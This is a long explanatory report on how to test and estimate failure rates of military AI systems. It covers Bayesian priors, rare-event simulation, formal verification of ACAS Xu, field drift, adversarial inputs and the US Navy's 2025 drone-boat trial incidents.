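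If the navy starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, it needs about 3,000 contacts without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, almost the same number as before. Suppose the same model has already handled 2,000 contacts without a failure on another class of ship in similar waters. An assessor who gives that record full credit needs only about 1,000 more, while one who counts it at half its value because the cameras differ needs about 2,000 more.

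Under the flat prior, after 3,000 clean contacts, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is only about 50%. A clean record is therefore weak grounds for expecting another of the same length.

The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the prior. A contractor who starts out very confident in the classifier can reach the required figure after very little testing. Few experts can describe their beliefs about every possible failure rate, so a prior's exact shape may reflect mathematical convenience rather than evidence.

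### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues proposed a conservative way to choose the prior. An expert states one belief, for example 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result.

Before any testing, the worst case is a 99% probability that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 and a 1% probability that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the first trial is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 95, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

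Fifty clean trials rule out certain failure. The worst case now assigns the doubtful 1% to a failure rate of about 1 in 50, because a much worse system would probably have failed already and a much better one would add little risk. The chance of failure on the next trial falls to about 1 in 1,750.

Most of that assurance comes from the expert's initial confidence rather than the 50 trials. If the expert had been only 90% confident, the same trials would give about 1 in 780. The navy should therefore examine the reasons for the 99% confidence at least as closely as the test results.

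This method cannot support a failure rate below the 1 in 2,000 that the expert named, however long the clean record. Bishop and colleagues show that the limit disappears if the expert also believes there is some chance that the software has no faults. That belief could be reasonable for a short program that engineers have formally verified, but it is hard to defend for a classifier that has to label any vessel in any weather.

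The method also shows when a test is not worth starting. Salako and Zhao find that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level, and the assessor allows for dependent trials, a long run of good results will eventually reduce confidence instead of increasing it. Each failure also greatly increases the amount of testing required afterwards.

This approach suits a retrained classifier. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work in which assessors applied evidence from an old system to a new one when they had reason to believe the new one was no worse. For the patrol ships, the reason might be that the new model makes no more errors than the old one in each type of weather and on each type of vessel. Without such a reason, assessors should give the old record little weight.

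*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to tests in which the software sometimes failed. It gives the lowest chance, based on the expert's stated beliefs, that the software will handle a chosen number of future demands correctly. A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, so the navy could not simply multiply out the worst-case figure for the next contact over a month's 10,000 contacts. It would have to find the worst case for the whole month. Salako and Muhammad also caution that small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

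### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. In April 2024, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced that machine-learning programs had flown it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. DARPA counted 21 test flights. Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

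The dogfights took up only some of the 21 flights, so the statement does not establish that all 21 passed without a takeover. If they did, the record excludes only failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13% of flights. A single takeover would raise that bound to 21%.

According to DARPA, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same program. The 13% figure assumes that they did. If a version flew only three times, all without a takeover, those flights would exclude only rates above 63% for that version.

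The flights showed that a learned program could control a real fighter in close manoeuvres, which was their purpose. There were far too few of them to show that the program was as safe as other military aircraft. In 2023, the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. To rule out a rate that high, one unchanged program would need to fly about 103,000 hours without such a mishap. Takeovers are more frequent than crashes, so counting them would give useful evidence much sooner, but engineers would then have to estimate how many takeovers prevented a crash.

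### Who tests weapons in the United States

US practice divides testing between developmental and operational testers. Developmental testers, who work for the contractor or the government, look for faults in the design before production or first use. Operational testers work for the government and examine whether the system does its job in realistic conditions. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes these roles. Each service runs its own tests, and the Navy's operational testers belong to its Operational Test and Evaluation Force.

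Two offices in the Department of Defense oversee the services' testing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering makes policy for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational and live-fire testing, and by law must approve the operational test plans of major programmes.

For the patrol ships, developmental testers could run the classifier on thousands of stored pictures. Operational testers would put it on a ship with an ordinary crew, which would meet 500 contacts in a month. If none were falsely labeled, the testers could rule out only false-label rates above about 1 in 170. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that the crew never saw a false label, and the testers would then learn nothing about whether the crew would catch one. Operational testers can learn more about the crew by inserting false labels, while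 the larger developmental test measures how often such labels arise.

This division suits equipment whose design is fixed before the operational test. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of a 2023 National Academies study of the US Air Force, concluded that the traditional process failed for AI. Because a deployed model encounters unfamiliar conditions, its developers have to monitor, retrain and retest it throughout its service. The study found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E." Many commercial retraining tools also rely on a fast, constant data connection, which a forward base may lack in a crisis.

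Those findings describe one service in 2023, and the rules have since changed. In December 2024 the Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

In December 2025, GAO found that general test policy still lagged behind the methods leading companies use to develop products quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (computer models of the product) and keep asking users for feedback. Policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, largely did not. Major programmes and the middle tier account for most spending on weapons.

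GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to MeriTalk, the Navy refused to require test plans that set out how programmes would collect continuing user feedback. It argued that it already told programmes in its policy to work with fleet operators. GAO stood by the recommendation.

Repeated testing cycles suit the way developers build learned models, but they conflict with the need for a long test record. Each cycle may improve the classifier but leave fewer trials of the version that goes to sea. A programme could resolve this by testing in short cycles during development, then freezing one version and running a full statistical test on it before release.

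That last test needs somebody outside the programme to check whether the trials were representative and who judged the failures. The capacity for such checks has shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the operational test director's office to cut staff and drop work the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts. A further memorandum in November 2025 directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline requirements.

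GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation, found that by June 2026 the office no longer had the staff to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list in the same depth. Officers who assess individual programmes said they had been given more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. They saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared the services might use the middle-tier route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

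## Simulation, failure search and formal proof

The patrol ships will not meet enough contacts in their service lives to check their estimated rate of wrong shots. Engineers can still study such rare failures by estimating their rate in simulation, searching a simulator for examples, or proving mathematically that a particular failure cannot happen within stated limits. An assessor needs to know which of these a contractor is offering, because finding examples of failure does not establish how often failures happen, and a proof usually covers only part of a system.

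### Rare-event simulation

In a plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws contacts from the operational profile and testers count the wrong shots. At the earlier invented rate of 5 wrong shots in 10 million contacts, they would have to simulate 50 million contacts to see about 25 wrong shots. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The computer draws dangerous conditions much more often than they occur in real use, and testers give each failure a weight that corrects for this:

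estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated contacts, and xᵢ is the conditions of contact number i. F is 1 if the contact ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Those conditions have probability p in the real profile and q in the simulation. If the simulation draws a condition 1,000 times too often, each failure in that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, the condition makes up a share q of the runs and each of its failures counts p/q, so the oversampling cancels out. The estimate is therefore right on average for any q, as long as the simulation can draw every condition in which the system can fail.

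In an invented example, almost all wrong shots involve a vessel in thick fog with a dead transponder, and 1 contact in 10,000 fits this description. Testers simulate 10,000 contacts and put half of them in those conditions.

| | Fog and dead transponder | All other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share in real use (p) | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share in the simulation (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of one failure (p/q) | 0.0002 | About 2 |
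| Simulated contacts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong shots | 25 | 0 |

The estimate is 25 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 5 wrong shots in 10 million contacts. With 25 failures, chance alone could have put the estimate anywhere from about 3 to 7 in 10 million. A plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

The estimate is weakest in the right-hand column, where one wrong shot would have added 2/10,000 and made the total about 400 times as large. In ordinary conditions, 5,000 contacts without a failure rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,700. The low estimate holds only if ordinary conditions cause almost no wrong shots, and the testers need other evidence for that.

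Errors in the profile carry straight over into the estimate. If 1 contact in 2,000 were a fogbound vessel with a dead transponder, instead of 1 in 10,000, the true rate would be five times the estimate, and the fleet would fire on 0.3 civilian vessels a year instead of 0.06. The estimate will also be wrong if simulated watch officers catch twice as many false labels as real ones do, or if the simulated pictures lack the smoke and jamming of a war. Simulating more contacts narrows the margin of error around the estimate but does not correct these mistakes.

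Multilevel splitting is a related method for cases where testers don't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. Suppose an image classifier mislabels one in a million slight variations of a ferry picture as "hostile". Testers generate 1,000 random variations and keep the 100 that come closest to the wrong label. They then generate 1,000 new variations from those 100, and repeat the process. Each round keeps the closest tenth, so six rounds reach variations with a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after 6,000 trials instead of several million. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to image classifiers. The method requires a measure of how close each trial came to failure.

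### Adaptive stress testing

If testers only want to know how a system could fail, they can have a program search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because some failures are always possible. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve at the last moment, and no self-driving car could avoid the crash.

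The search runs as follows:

1. Engineers define the failure and build a simulator of the system and its surroundings. Random disturbances, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, each have a known probability.
2. The simulation starts from a fixed opening situation. At each time step, a learning program chooses the next disturbance.
3. The program's score for each step is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so an unlikely disturbance lowers the total.
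4. If the run ends in a failure, the program earns a large bonus. Otherwise it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the system missed failing.
5. The program repeats the run many times. It returns more often to choices that scored well but keeps trying new ones, and finally reports the sequence with the best score.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best-scoring failure is the most likely one the program has found, though a more likely one may exist.

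Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The team could not read ACAS X's internal state, so the search chose random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulator's random draws. The team could reproduce any encounter by replaying its seeds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes choosing seeds as an alternative to explicitly controlling every part of a complicated simulator.

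The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search.

Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to an alert, and the aircraft crossed in altitude during that time. The pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft sent each other conflicting messages and all three received the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.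 They could do so without knowing how often it would occur, which is the main attraction of a failure search.

### From found failures to a frequency

The 18 failures in 100 encounters do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report that a later prototype of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000 across about 6 million simulated encounters. The search's success rate was about 1,000 times higher because the program made 2,000 attempts at each encounter and steered them towards failure. With more attempts, it would probably have succeeded more often against the same system.

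The team gives a likelihood for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the altitude crossings. This is a probability density for one exact sequence of manoeuvres, so it isn't a frequency either. Many slightly different sequences also end in a near collision, and the frequency of near collisions depends on all of them, including those the search never reached. When the search finds no failure, the opening situation may be safe, or the program may have missed one.

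The same problem affects comparisons between systems. The team searched from 2,700 opening situations for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and found 28 near collisions, from 10 of the openings. When it searched for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, it found 39, from 22 openings. ACAS X also did better in the larger simulations, where it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. But the ratio of 39 to 28 does not measure how much safer ACAS X is, because both counts depend on which encounters the team happened to search.

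The results of a failure search also depend on the simulator. Lee and colleagues simulated sensors with no noise and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. They left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive, so they consider some of the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied.

A navy could use the two methods together. If a search found that the patrol ships tend to fire on ferries that turn towards them at dusk, testers could use importance sampling to simulate that situation more often and estimate how much it contributes to the overall failure rate. This would reduce, but not remove, the risk of overlooking a dangerous condition.

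### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, which no amount of sampling can do, but the proof covers only a precisely stated property of a mathematical model. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied formal verification to prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft.

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is "clear of conflict". The original design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft computers. Developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 internal nodes in six layers. Earlier certification work had tested the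 system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

Each of the 300 nodes is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If engineers knew which nodes were positive, the network would reduce to linear equations, which a standard method can solve. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex solver avoids trying them all. It first allows nodes to break the ReLU rule, then repairs those that do, and considers the positive and zero cases separately only for nodes that repeatedly need repair. After it had done this for about 10% of the nodes, it often didn't need to do so for the rest.

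To prove a property, engineers ask the solver for an input that violates it. The solver either finds such an input, called a counterexample, or establishes that none exists. It may also run out of time. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
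| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
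| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |

The first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 counterexamples to the second turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The engineers had stated a requirement that the system did not need to meet. Omitting a necessary requirement would be more dangerous, since a solver checks only the requirements it is given.

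Even a successful proof covers only the stated range of inputs and a single piece of advice. It does not cover how the aircraft responds, or a whole encounter in which the advice changes as both aircraft move. It also assumes that the five input numbers are correct, so a faulty sensor can lead to bad advice from a network that satisfies every property. The solver used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues added checks on the rounding error but acknowledge that these do not guarantee the results.

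### Larger networks and images

Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier solvers could handle. They also showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. A solver may therefore prove a property of one network in minutes and fail on another network of the same size.

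Formal proof is harder for the patrol ships' classifier. Even a small greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives a network 10,000 inputs, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network, and nobody can define "ferry" as a range of pixel values. Engineers can instead try to prove that no slight change to a particular picture will change its label. Such a proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it, and does not show that the label is correct. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every picture "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless.

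In 2021, Dong and colleagues still named model size and the number of inputs as the main limits on solvers like Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique "holds potential for verifying real-world DNNs" (deep neural networks). That is a cautious claim nine years after the original proofs, and it doesn't establish how large an image classifier a solver can now handle. A navy that receives a proof should ask for the size of the network, the exact range of inputs and how many attempts timed out.

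### A reliability estimate for an underwater vehicle

Engineers can combine proofs and test results into a single failure rate if they know how often each situation occurs. Suppose a proof rules out dangerous advice in 90% of an uncrewed aircraft's encounters. If engineers then test 900 encounters from the other 10% without a failure, they can rule out rates above 1 in 300 there, and above 1 in 3,000 overall. Without the proof, they would have to test about 9,000 encounters. This reduction in testing depends on the 90% figure, which comes from the operational profile, not the proof.

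Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to image classifiers, with part of their funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

failure rate = Σ (share of real inputs in the cell) × (failure rate within the cell)

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers make the cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They base the size on the smallest distance between two known examples with different labels.
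2. They estimate from operating data how often real inputs fall in each cell.
3. They generate random inputs within each cell and count the wrong labels. A formal proof could replace some of this sampling.
4. They multiply the two figures for each cell, add up the results and calculate the uncertainty.

The team first tried this on artificial data whose inputs were points in a square, which it divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier had mislabelled 1.8% of the points in an ordinary test, but the new method gave a failure rate of 0.49%. An unweighted average over the cells gave 0.30%. The weighted figure of 0.49% was higher because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs were also most common.

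In this example, the team reports an upper confidence bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The team's formula adds about two standard deviations to the estimate, so the reported variance would give a bound near 0.9%. The published bound matches the formula only if the figure in the variance column is a standard deviation.

The low estimate itself may also be wrong, because many cells contain no labelled example and the team takes the classifier's most frequent answer in such a cell as the correct one. If the patrol ships' classifier labelled every picture of a new ferry design as hostile, and the navy had no labelled pictures of that ferry, none of those labels would count as errors. Dong and colleagues call the assumption behind this rule strong and suggest paying people to label doubtful cells.

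A full division into cells is impossible for real pictures. The underwater vehicle's colour pictures contain 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in two would produce more than 10^59,000 cells. The team therefore used a second neural network to compress each picture to eight numbers. The team used these numbers to estimate how common each kind of picture was, then tested small neighbourhoods around a random sample of pictures.

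In this study the vehicle existed only in simulation, where it followed a route through a virtual wave tank and had to recognise six objects: a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and its docking cage. The developers trained its recognition network on pictures from a larger virtual pool. Dong and colleagues plot the estimated failure rate against the number of neighbourhoods they sampled, but give no single final figure in the text. They conclude that adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed pictures, lowered the vehicle's failure rate. The same training worked less well on a real ground robot that read traffic signs. Its average precision, a measure of how well it detected the signs, fell from 0.98 to 0.81, and the team warns that a loss of this size can outweigh the gain in robustness.

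The team traced how a wrong label from the classifier could pass from object recognition to route planning and bring the vehicle too close to an underwater structure. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, then shows how reliable the classifier has to be for a given risk of collision. The team suggests basing the acceptable risk on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but notes that the data to measure that performance may be lacking. The argument builds on safety templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the same defence laboratory. In these templates, engineers list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and must answer them.

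Dong and colleagues give several such reasons themselves. Their method rests on seven assumptions, including that the collected data match real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They admit that the first may not hold, because developers often collect equal numbers of each type of object, and that the second is hard to justify. They also removed pictures that showed more than one type of object. The estimate covers only whether the network names an object correctly, not whether it locates the object, detects it in time and keeps track of it. The navy would have to assess all of these limits before using the result to estimate wrong shots by a patrol ship in a crowded strait, where several vessels often appear in one picture.

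## Why field failure rates differ from test rates

A test measures how often a system fails on the inputs testers gave it, at the time of the test. In service the rate can be much higher, or occasionally lower, even if the software doesn't change. The mix of inputs may differ from the test's and may keep changing for years. An opponent may look for inputs that the system handles badly. The outbreak of a war changes both what the ships meet and how readily they fire. An assessor has to treat these causes separately. For example, more test pictures can correct for an unusual mix of vessels, but they can't show how a crew will behave in a war.

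### Averages and weak subgroups

The patrol ships' classifier puts a false "hostile" label on about 1 contact in 1,000. Suppose this average combines two very different groups. Familiar vessels, of types that were common in the training data, make up 98% of the traffic, and the classifier mislabels 1 in 10,000 of them. The other 2% are unfamiliar, and it mislabels 4.5% of those:

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.045 = 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000

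Of the fleet's 120 false labels a year, 108 are for the 2,400 unfamiliar vessels. The classifier is 450 times as likely to falsely label an unfamiliar vessel as a familiar one, so a captain who knows only the average rate will trust it far too much when an unfamiliar vessel appears.

Suppose the navy moves the ships to a strait where 20% of the vessels are unfamiliar. The model's error rate within each group stays the same, but its overall rate becomes 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.045 = 0.00908, about nine times the old one. The fleet would get about 1,090 false labels a year. If the crews caught the same share of them as before, the ships would fire on a civilian vessel about every two years instead of every 17.

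A test can also miss the weak group's errors entirely. If a test library of 3,000 contacts includes only six unfamiliar vessels, this classifier has a 56% chance of making no false labels, though a test of this length should limit that chance to 5%.

Kroll and Berzins give the example of a naval surveillance system that searches pictures of the sea for periscopes. The available data contain far more pictures of empty ocean than of enemy periscopes, and nobody can collect a large and varied set of pictures of real periscopes. If a million test pictures include 20 periscopes, a system that misses all 20 is still right 99.998% of the time. Developers can add simulated periscopes, but they cannot ensure that these resemble the ones a ship will meet in a future conflict.

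An overall failure rate can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. In this invented comparison, testers try classifier C mostly in fog and classifier D mostly in clear weather.

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 2 errors in 1,000 (0.2%) | 12 errors in 4,000 (0.3%) |
| Fog | 80 errors in 4,000 (2%) | 30 errors in 1,000 (3%) |
| All contacts | 82 errors in 5,000 (1.6%) | 42 errors in 5,000 (0.8%) |

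Classifier C is better in both kinds of weather but looks twice as bad overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Kroll and Berzins note that it is quite common in real applications. A navy that compared contractors by their overall error rates could buy the worse product because its maker had tested it in easier weather.

### Drift after the test

Even a test with the right mix of vessels goes out of date. Shipowners buy new designs, fishing crews fit faster engines, and ferries move elsewhere when a port closes. These changes cause distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Engineers call it drift when it builds up over time. The correct label for an image can also change. If an armed group starts to attack from ordinary fishing boats, an image that used to show a civilian vessel may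 now show a hostile one.

According to Kroll and Berzins, programs that predict sepsis in intensive-care patients were praised at first, but some became less useful over the years in the same hospital, and others worked well in one hospital but less well in another. The suspected causes include staff turnover and differences in how care teams record their decisions. Kroll and Berzins also cite a study in which researchers rebuilt standard image test sets with new pictures. Leading models did poorly on the new pictures, which suggests that their developers had fitted them too closely to the old ones. Neither example is military, but in both, systems performed worse than their original tests had indicated.

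A navy could correct for drift if it knew each month how many labels were wrong. That information is rare in service because pictures from a ship's camera arrive without correct labels. Many companies employ large numbers of people to label operating data, and they are tempted to cut back to save money. Suppose naval inspectors establish the true identity of a random 1% of the patrol ships' contacts, or 100 a month across the fleet. If the false-label rate rose ninefold overnight, the inspectors would still have a 40% chance of finding no false labels in the first month.

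Counting "hostile" labels gives a quicker signal and requires no inspectors. In the strait, the count would jump from about 10 a month to about 90. During tension, however, officers might mistake the increase for a real threat. The count also can't reveal hostile vessels that the classifier labels civilian, since they add nothing to it.

The contacts that crews do check can mislead developers too. If ships approach only the vessels labelled hostile, the navy will learn about its false alarms but rarely about attack boats labelled civilian, and a model retrained on those records will have few examples of that error to learn from. Kroll and Berzins describe a similar loop in police software that sends patrols to districts with many reported crimes, where the patrols then report more. Inspecting some contacts at random breaks the loop, but it takes time that a captain could have spent on suspicious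 vessels.

Developers could instead let the model keep learning at sea. It would adapt to changes in the traffic, but it could lose its ability to recognise rare vessels that last appeared many updates ago, a fault known as catastrophic forgetting. Each update would also need a new test record.

### Opponents who choose the inputs

An opponent may deliberately mislead a classifier, which can make a rare failure common. Suppose that 1 in a million of the pictures the ships would encounter by chance has a combination of features that makes the classifier label an attack boat civilian. A random test would almost certainly miss it. But an opponent who discovers the combination can use it in every attack, so its frequency then depends on how often the opponent attacks.

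Adversarial examples are inputs that someone crafts to make a network give a wrong answer. Many differ only slightly from inputs that the network handles correctly. In 2021 Berzins reported that no published defence was viable, although his own team had developed one that outperformed all earlier methods. A year later Kroll and Berzins wrote that all known defences had failed, and that a recent advance had helped but had not solved the problem. Both assessments describe the methods of their time, so a buyer should ask for results against attacks that are current when the navy takes delivery.

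Some defences also make a system perform worse in ordinary use, as Dong and colleagues found with the robot that read traffic signs. A formal proof would cover even small changes that no attacker has tried, but in 2026 *Conv-Reluplex* still described proofs for real-world networks only as a potential use of its technique.

Jamming a system's radio and navigation signals is a cruder way to interfere with its inputs, and the war in Ukraine provides field evidence of its effects. Anduril, a US maker of drones and military software, says its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war under intense electronic warfare, which left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15% (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). Ukrainian personnel also said the Ghost struggled under Russian jamming of satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling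 Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril says it then redesigned the Ghost and that the new version met performance standards both in Ukraine and in US government tests. Those results may not last, because Russian units can change their jamming in response.

How often an opponent attacks depends partly on what he expects to gain, which game theory can express in a simple model. Suppose he can disguise an attack boat so that the classifier labels it civilian. A successful attack is worth G to him, and a failed one costs him L. The crew inspects a share c of the nearby vessels that have a "civilian" label, and an inspection always exposes an attack boat. On average, he gains by attacking when:

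(1 − c) × G > c × L, or equivalently c < G / (G + L)

In peacetime, an opponent might lose four times as much from a failed attack as he would gain from a successful one. Inspecting more than 20% of the vessels would then deter him. If a war made his gain from success equal to his loss from failure, the crew would have to inspect more than 50%. A crew that inspected 30% throughout would see no attacks in peacetime and as many as the opponent had boats for in wartime, even though neither the classifier nor the crew's routine had changed.

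The navy can adapt as well. If one inspection costs k and an undetected attack costs D, inspections are worthwhile only when q, the share of attack boats among those vessels, is above k/D. If q were lower, the crew would stop inspecting and the opponent would attack more often, and if it were higher, the crew would inspect every vessel and the opponent would stop attacking. In theory, q therefore settles at k/D. If an undetected attack costs 10,000 times as much as an inspection, about 1 in 10,000 of these vessels would be an attack boat. Changes in the classifier's ordinary error rate would not affect this figure as long as the disguise kept working.

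Nobody knows G, L or D accurately, and real opponents miscalculate, so the model is more useful for identifying which changes would trigger attacks than for predicting how many there will be. It also shows why a record without attacks may be poor evidence about the next year, since the opponent may have been waiting until a successful attack became more valuable.

### Peace, crisis and war

To replace the constant probability that Berzins criticised, an assessor can give each phase of a conflict its own rate and add the results:

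expected mishaps = λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + λ₃t₃

Here λ is the number of mishaps a year in a phase and t is the length of that phase in years. The table applies this to the patrol fleet over 20 years, with invented figures for each phase.

| Phase | Years | False "hostile" labels a year | Share that end in a shot | Wrong shots a year | Wrong shots in the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 18 | 120 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
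| Crisis | 1.5 | 240 | 1 in 500 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| War | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 5 |

The total is 6.8 wrong shots, nearly six times the 1.2 expected at a constant peacetime rate. The war takes up 2.5% of the time but accounts for almost three quarters of the wrong shots.

The fleet may never go to war. The navy should expect about 6.8 wrong shots if this war happens and 1.8 if the ships spend that half-year at peace instead. If the chance of war is 10%, the expected total falls to 2.3, which matches neither case. It would be better to give the official who accepts the risk a separate rate for each phase, along with the assumed chance of reaching it.

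Adding the terms is easy, but the wartime rates are hard to find. Test data come mostly from peacetime, and Kroll and Berzins doubt that the patterns in such data will hold for the events that concern the military most. If an adversary introduces a new vehicle, an image classifier trained on the old ones will not recognise it or detect that it is new. Exercises can show how crews behave under pressure, although crews know their lives are not at stake. Some of the terms could also fall in a war. For example, civilian ships may stay in port, leaving fewer vessels to mislabel. An assessor who multiplied the peacetime rate by a safety factor would miss such changes.

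### The 2025 drone-boat trials

The US Navy's 2025 trials of autonomous boats had three publicly reported incidents. No published account attributes any of them to an object-recognition error.

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal article of 27 November 2025 excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside, which summarises the same article, reports that over a dozen boats idled. Personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats ashore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately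 corrected and checked the software configuration.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone boat, built by BlackSea Technologies, suddenly accelerated and overturned the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. A Navy command confirmed the capsizing to DefenseScoop. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists it as *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command*.

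The third incident followed in July, also off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another ran into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and reported in August 2025 that the two boats were made by BlackSea and its rival Saronic. The only source for the cause is an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that the June and July incidents both resulted from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

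The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. On the May launch, the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said large trials bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find faults. Chomsky reports that Anduril also said engineers had fixed the fault before testing resumed, and complained that journalists had picked a few setbacks out of thousands of tests a year.

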